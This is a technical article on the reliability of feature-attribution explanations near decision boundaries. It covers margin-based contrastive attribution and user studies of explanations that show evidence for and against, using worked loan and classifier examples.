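Small changes matter most near a boundary, so explanations might be least reliable where people need them. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and receive the same prediction. The boundary near them twists sharply, so the gradient makes cholesterol the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other. With a smoother boundary, the two explanations agree.

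GPEC estimates how uncertain an explanation is, based on both noise in the attribution method, such as the random sampling in many Shapley calculations, and the shape of the boundary. It samples points on the boundary, measures the distance $d$ between each pair along the boundary, and calculates their similarity as $e^{-\lambda d}$, where the user sets $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, two points 1 unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the distance along it is 3, their similarity is 0.05.

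GPEC compares two inputs by averaging these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points near the inputs. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the explanation for a new input from the explanations of similar inputs. Uncertainty rises where the boundary is complicated because nearby explanations provide less information there.

In an artificial example with a boundary that oscillates in the middle and flattens towards the edges, GPEC's uncertainty estimates were highest in the middle. Hill and colleagues also simplified the models by penalising complexity during training. With the strongest penalty, average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 on German Credit, a loan dataset, and from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

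These results partly reflect GPEC's design, which includes the assumption that explanations differ more around a complicated boundary. Its estimates therefore rise there whether or not the explanations actually vary. BayesLIME provides more independent evidence because it estimates uncertainty without using the boundary. Its average estimate also fell on MNIST, from 2.452 to 0.737, and on German Credit, from 0.085 to 0.045, but hardly changed on the other two tabular datasets.

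The results don't show that closeness to the boundary alone makes an explanation unstable. A linear model has the same weights on both sides of its boundary, so a small change in the input changes the contributions only slightly, even when it flips the decision. A small change in Ben's debt ratio could flip the decision about him but would barely alter the explanation.

Wang and colleagues prove a result that points in the opposite direction from the objection. Suppose the slope at an input changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, at least as far as the nearest boundary point $\mathbf{x}'$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to GPEC's.) If $\mathbf{g}$ is the slope at the input and $\mathbf{n}$ the direction perpendicular to the boundary at $\mathbf{x}'$, then

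$$\lVert \mathbf{n} - \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' \rVert.$$

The closer an input is to the boundary, the better its gradient describes that boundary. With $\lambda = 2$ and a distance of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. But in a ReLU network, which consists of many linear pieces, the slope can jump from one piece to the next, and $\lambda$ may then be too large for this guarantee to be useful.

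Training can make the condition more realistic. On ImageNet, the average distance between the ordinary gradient and the slope at the boundary was 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The distance between integrated gradients and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. The proof and these measurements support smoothing the model to make its explanations more stable, although smoothing may also change its decisions.

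Another option is to test each explanation for stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) checks whether the scores of the selected features are far enough from all other scores. If we require a gap of 0.05 between magnitudes, Ana's income passes as her single main feature, at 0.28 against 0.06 for the next feature. A list of her top two features fails, because debt ratio and missed payments are only 0.02 apart. A reliable sign also requires a contribution to be far enough from zero, which a gap between features doesn't guarantee.

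*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) measures the proportion of changes, up to a given size, that leave the prediction the same. On a borderline input, this stability rate may be low even if the explanation is accurate, because small changes do alter the decision. It is better to measure changes in the contributions separately from changes in the decision.

### A small margin and an uncertain model

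A small margin doesn't show whether the model is right to place an input near its threshold. If a lender has thousands of past customers like Ana, and half of them repaid their loans, a probability near 50% is well founded, and more data of the same kind would not make the decision easier. Ben's 55% may be little more than a guess if his combination of high income and heavy debt is rare in the training data.

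*Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) separates two kinds of uncertainty, using a model that can assign weight to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Discord is high when evidence for different classes conflicts, and for most models it peaks near the decision boundary. Non-specificity is high when the evidence doesn't narrow down the classes.

Suppose the model puts half its weight on "will repay" and half on "won't repay". Then discord is 1 and non-specificity is 0. If it instead puts all its weight on "either", discord is 0 and non-specificity is 1. When we turn these weights into probabilities, both cases give a 50% chance of repayment.

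Total support and opposition differ from these measures, although they look similar. Ana's low totals show that her features have little effect relative to the reference point, not that the model lacks data about people like her. Ben's high totals show that large contributions nearly cancel. They suggest that his decision is somewhat fragile, since a 5% error in his support would change his margin by 0.45, while the same error in Ana's would change hers by 0.015. The lender could check whether such errors are likely by retraining the model on different samples of its data and seeing how often Ben's decision changes.

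A large margin doesn't make a decision correct. The Lending Club model that Albini and colleagues explained was right on only 56.0% of test loans at its chosen threshold. A lender using such a model would still have to disclose the factors that led to a denial, even if the applicant would have repaid.

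## How should a practitioner choose between the two modes?

The choice between DLBacktrace's two modes depends on whether the practitioner needs the sign of a feature's effect. Default mode suits questions about how strongly a feature affects one score, and contrastive mode suits questions about whether the feature raised or lowered that score. Neither mode compares two classes, so someone who wants to know why a model chose one class over another has to explain the margin between their scores, and then decide how to treat the signs of the attributions.

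### Seven steps, in order

1. State the question. "What raised the billing score?" is about one logit, "Why billing rather than technical?" is about a margin, and "Which units can we delete?" is about the size of effects. All the later steps depend on this one.
2. Check how many logits the model has. If a yes-or-no model has one logit, that logit minus its threshold is already the margin. With several softmax logits, a single logit includes evidence that the classes share, so it can't explain the choice between them.
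3. Compute the margin, which shows whether the decision was close. Wang and Wang's blurring tests covered only images whose second class had a probability above 10%. If no third class is plausible, that means a margin below about 2.2, which is a reasonable rough cutoff for a close call.
4. If the question is "why this rather than that", choose the contrast class. Use the runner-up for a close call, the correct label for a mistake, and otherwise the alternative the reader has in mind. This comes before anyone interprets the signs, because a feature can favour the target over one class and count against it compared with another.
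5. Choose a reference point and use it for every class. It can also reverse a sign, as it did for Cara's debt ratio.
6. Decide whether opposing evidence must be visible. Keep the signs if anyone will read the result as reasons for or against a decision. Magnitudes are enough for finding parts of a network that have little effect.
7. Test the explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and running the model again. Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so it isn't enough for a result to look plausible.

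Some questions compare two inputs instead of two classes, as when an employer asks why one job candidate ranked above another. Both candidates have the same kind of score, so there is no contrast class, and the second candidate is the reference point for the first. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*, recommend also listing the attributes on which the lower-ranked candidate did better. People tend to favour whoever is at the top of a list, and giving only the reasons that support the winner could strengthen that bias.

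A DLBacktrace user can explain a margin by replacing the network's last layer with one that has a single output, whose weights and bias are the target class's minus the contrast class's. For billing against technical, the weights of "invoice", "error" and "account" become 3, −2.5 and 0, and the example message's output is the margin, 0.5. Under the November 2024 rule, default mode would then give the three words 0.55, 0.45 and 0, compared with 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 for the billing logit. This follows from the published algorithm, but the releases have no setting for it, so an engineer would have to build the modified network and check the results.

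### Recommendations by situation

| Situation | What to explain | Signs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The scores the network must preserve | Magnitudes | Reasoning. Malik and colleagues pruned networks by relevance but did not compare sign treatments |
| Overall feature importance | Each class's logit and the most important margins, over many inputs | Average magnitude, with the signed average beside it | Reasoning |
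| Confident prediction | The target's logit | Signed | Experiment on bird images, where comparing classes made little difference |
| Two look-alike classes | The margin between them | Signed | Experiments on image classifiers |
| Score near a threshold | The score minus the threshold, with a reference group just across it | Support and opposition shown separately | Mostly reasoning. Simulated borrowers gained modestly from a similar reference group |
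| Misclassification | The predicted class's logit minus the correct class's | Signed | Reasoning and individual examples |
| Wrong token | The wrong token's logit minus an acceptable token's | Signed | Experiments on grammar, with small gains |
| Regression | The predicted value | Signed | Reasoning |

A signed average alone can mislead as a measure of overall importance. A feature that adds 2 to half the scores and subtracts 2 from the other half averages zero, although it affects every prediction. The Arya-xAI documentation suggests normalising each input's relevance before combining inputs, which gives every input equal weight. Income accounts for 70% of the total magnitude in Ana's explanation and 34% in Ben's, so its normalised average is 52%. If the lender adds up the raw magnitudes instead, income's share is 35%, because Ben's contributions are much larger. Normalising is better for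 describing the typical explanation, and raw magnitudes are better for finding which features move the scores most.

For misclassifications, the evidence consists of cases like one from Eriksson and colleagues, in which the weighted contrast for a bird picture's most likely class highlighted a few spots of background. This suggested that the network might be using something other than the bird. Blurring those spots and running the network again would show whether they affected its prediction.

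### Testing an explanation on the margin

A removal test should record both the target's logit and the margin, because they can lead to different conclusions. This table shows the results of removing one feature at a time from the animal classifier.

| Feature removed | A's logit | B's logit | Margin (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Body shape | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Stripes | 7.0 | 8.3 | −1.3 |
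| Background | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Body shape is the most important feature and stripes are the least important when judged by A's logit alone. The margin shows that removing stripes changes the decision, while removing body shape produces a tie. If removing a feature lowers the target's logit a lot but the margin very little, the feature raises both classes' logits. If the margin falls by more than the target's logit, as it does for stripes, the feature was also lowering the other class's logit.

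The supporting and opposing features need separate tests. Removing the strongest supporters should lower the margin, and removing the strongest opponents should raise it. DLBacktrace's default mode doesn't predict a direction, so removing its highest-ranked features should produce large changes, but these may be increases or decreases.

A few precautions make the result easier to trust:

- Remove the same number of features for every method, as Eriksson and colleagues did with pixels.
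- Remove a random set of the same size, to see how much of the change comes from damaging the input.
- Repeat the test with a second way of filling the gaps, such as the average colour instead of a blur.

This test checks a single explanation. It isn't a fair way to compare default and contrastive attributions, because each has an advantage on the quantity it was calculated to explain.

### Computing costs

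Comparing classes usually adds little or no computing time. Gradient×input takes one run of the model and one backward pass, and explaining a margin only requires subtracting one logit from the other before the backward pass. One backward pass from the target's log-odds gives the weighted contrast with all the other classes, whereas explaining every logit separately in a classifier of 200 bird species would take 200 passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 passes for either a logit or a margin.

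If the user wants to see each class's contributions separately, or wants separate explanations for several contrast classes, each class or contrast class needs its own pass.

Shapley values and erasure work by running the model on altered inputs. Every run produces all the logits, so the same runs can explain every margin. Using a reference group takes more computation. With six blocks of credit features, each reference applicant takes 64 runs, so a group of 100 would take 6,400.

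DLBacktrace's contrastive mode carries two relevance values through the network instead of one, so it should take somewhat longer than default mode. The developers report 12 to 18 seconds per explanation for a Llama model, so 1,000 explanations would take between three and five hours. With language models, though, the most time-consuming part may be having a person find the token where an answer went wrong and choose an alternative.

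### Do people decide better when they see both sides?

Even an accurate attribution may not help the person who reads it. Miller proposed evaluative AI, a design that gives people the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. Two experiments tested this idea with signed contributions and got different results.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to estimate the probability that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The Brier score measured the average squared error of these estimates, so lower is better. The model was wrong about half of the houses. Its explanations used weight of evidence, which measures how much a feature raises or lowers the log-odds of one class against all the others together.

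| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence about the prediction, but not the prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence about all three classes, but not the prediction | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

Over-reliance fell by about 20 points in both groups that did not see the prediction, so hiding the prediction probably accounts for most of that change. When the model was right, the evidence about the other classes cut wrongful disagreement from 41% to 24%.

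The full evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points compared with the usual design, which shows the prediction, but it also increased disagreement with correct ones by 6.6 points. If those rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, the harm would outweigh the benefit once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

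The participants' comments show how they used the signs. For one house, several noticed that the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, so they knew the case was close. For another, every contribution favoured "medium" and all the participants chose it, but the correct answer was "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no clear benefit from the framework. Each of the 375 participants estimated how likely four people were to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. The model was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample. Kornowicz split the model's Shapley values into evidence for and against, and showed participants both in bar charts with written descriptions.

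| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, shown on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score are not statistically significant, so they don't show whether the evidence helped or harmed. The extra time is statistically significant. In the group that had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened both sides for every person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing both sides takes more mental effort, although Kornowicz's participants did not report a significantly higher load.

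The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results. Kornowicz's task had more than three times as many features, and his model was more accurate. At 75% accuracy, the benefits and harms that Le and colleagues measured would roughly cancel out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task. A lender or hospital would therefore need to test an explanation on its own decisions.

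In a related study of fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), ChatGPT wrote reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. Seeing both reduced over-reliance compared with a one-sided explanation, but did not make people significantly more accurate than reading retrieved passages. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. For tasks like these, showing the source material may help as much as explaining the model.

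### Anticipating a person's mistake

The model's second choice isn't always the alternative a reader has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's suggestion with the answer people were most likely to give. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, and the screen also shows that many people would choose resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

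The study analysed 628 people in five groups. Each person answered five questions alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The results below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.

| Explanation | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | |
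| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Comparison with the likely human answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer, after they gave it | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw the comparison with the likely human answer scored 8 points higher on learning than those who saw only the AI's reasons. That difference is statistically significant but is less than half a question out of five. People who saw the comparison with their own answer did not do significantly better than those who saw only the AI's reasons. The likely human answer also led to scores 6 points higher than a random exercise did, but that difference is not significant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from predicting people's mistakes.

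The comparison didn't improve decisions while people had the AI's help, and it didn't reduce over-reliance. The design made over-reliance hard to reduce, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted human answer was wrong too. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases where the alternative is better than the AI's choice. They also note that they studied one task, recruited online workers and measured only short-term learning.

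These explanations begin with a calculation much like margin attribution. A linear model scores each exercise on its intensity, goals and setting, and the software subtracts one exercise's contributions from the other's. But the contrast class comes from a second model, trained on people's answers. GPT-4 then turns the signs of the differences into sentences and adds background facts, so participants never see the size of a contribution. The experiment so far supports telling people how two options differ, but it doesn't show that a heatmap or bar chart of the same contributions would teach them as much.

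Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for this kind of test. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Yin and Neubig's students rated contrastive erasure much more useful, although it barely improved their predictions.

### Common errors

- Treating DLBacktrace's contrastive mode as a comparison of classes. With three or more classes, its negative values do not point to a particular rival.
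- Reading magnitudes as support. A default map should not carry a label such as "reasons for approval", because some of its highest values may belong to reasons against.
- Leaving out the contrast class or the reference point. A reader who doesn't know them can't interpret the signs.

A short note beside the explanation prevents all three problems. For the help-desk message, it could read: "These scores are gradient×input attributions for the billing logit minus the technical logit, measured from an empty message, with signs kept. 'Invoice' scores +3.0, 'error' −2.5 and 'account' 0. The margin is 0.5."
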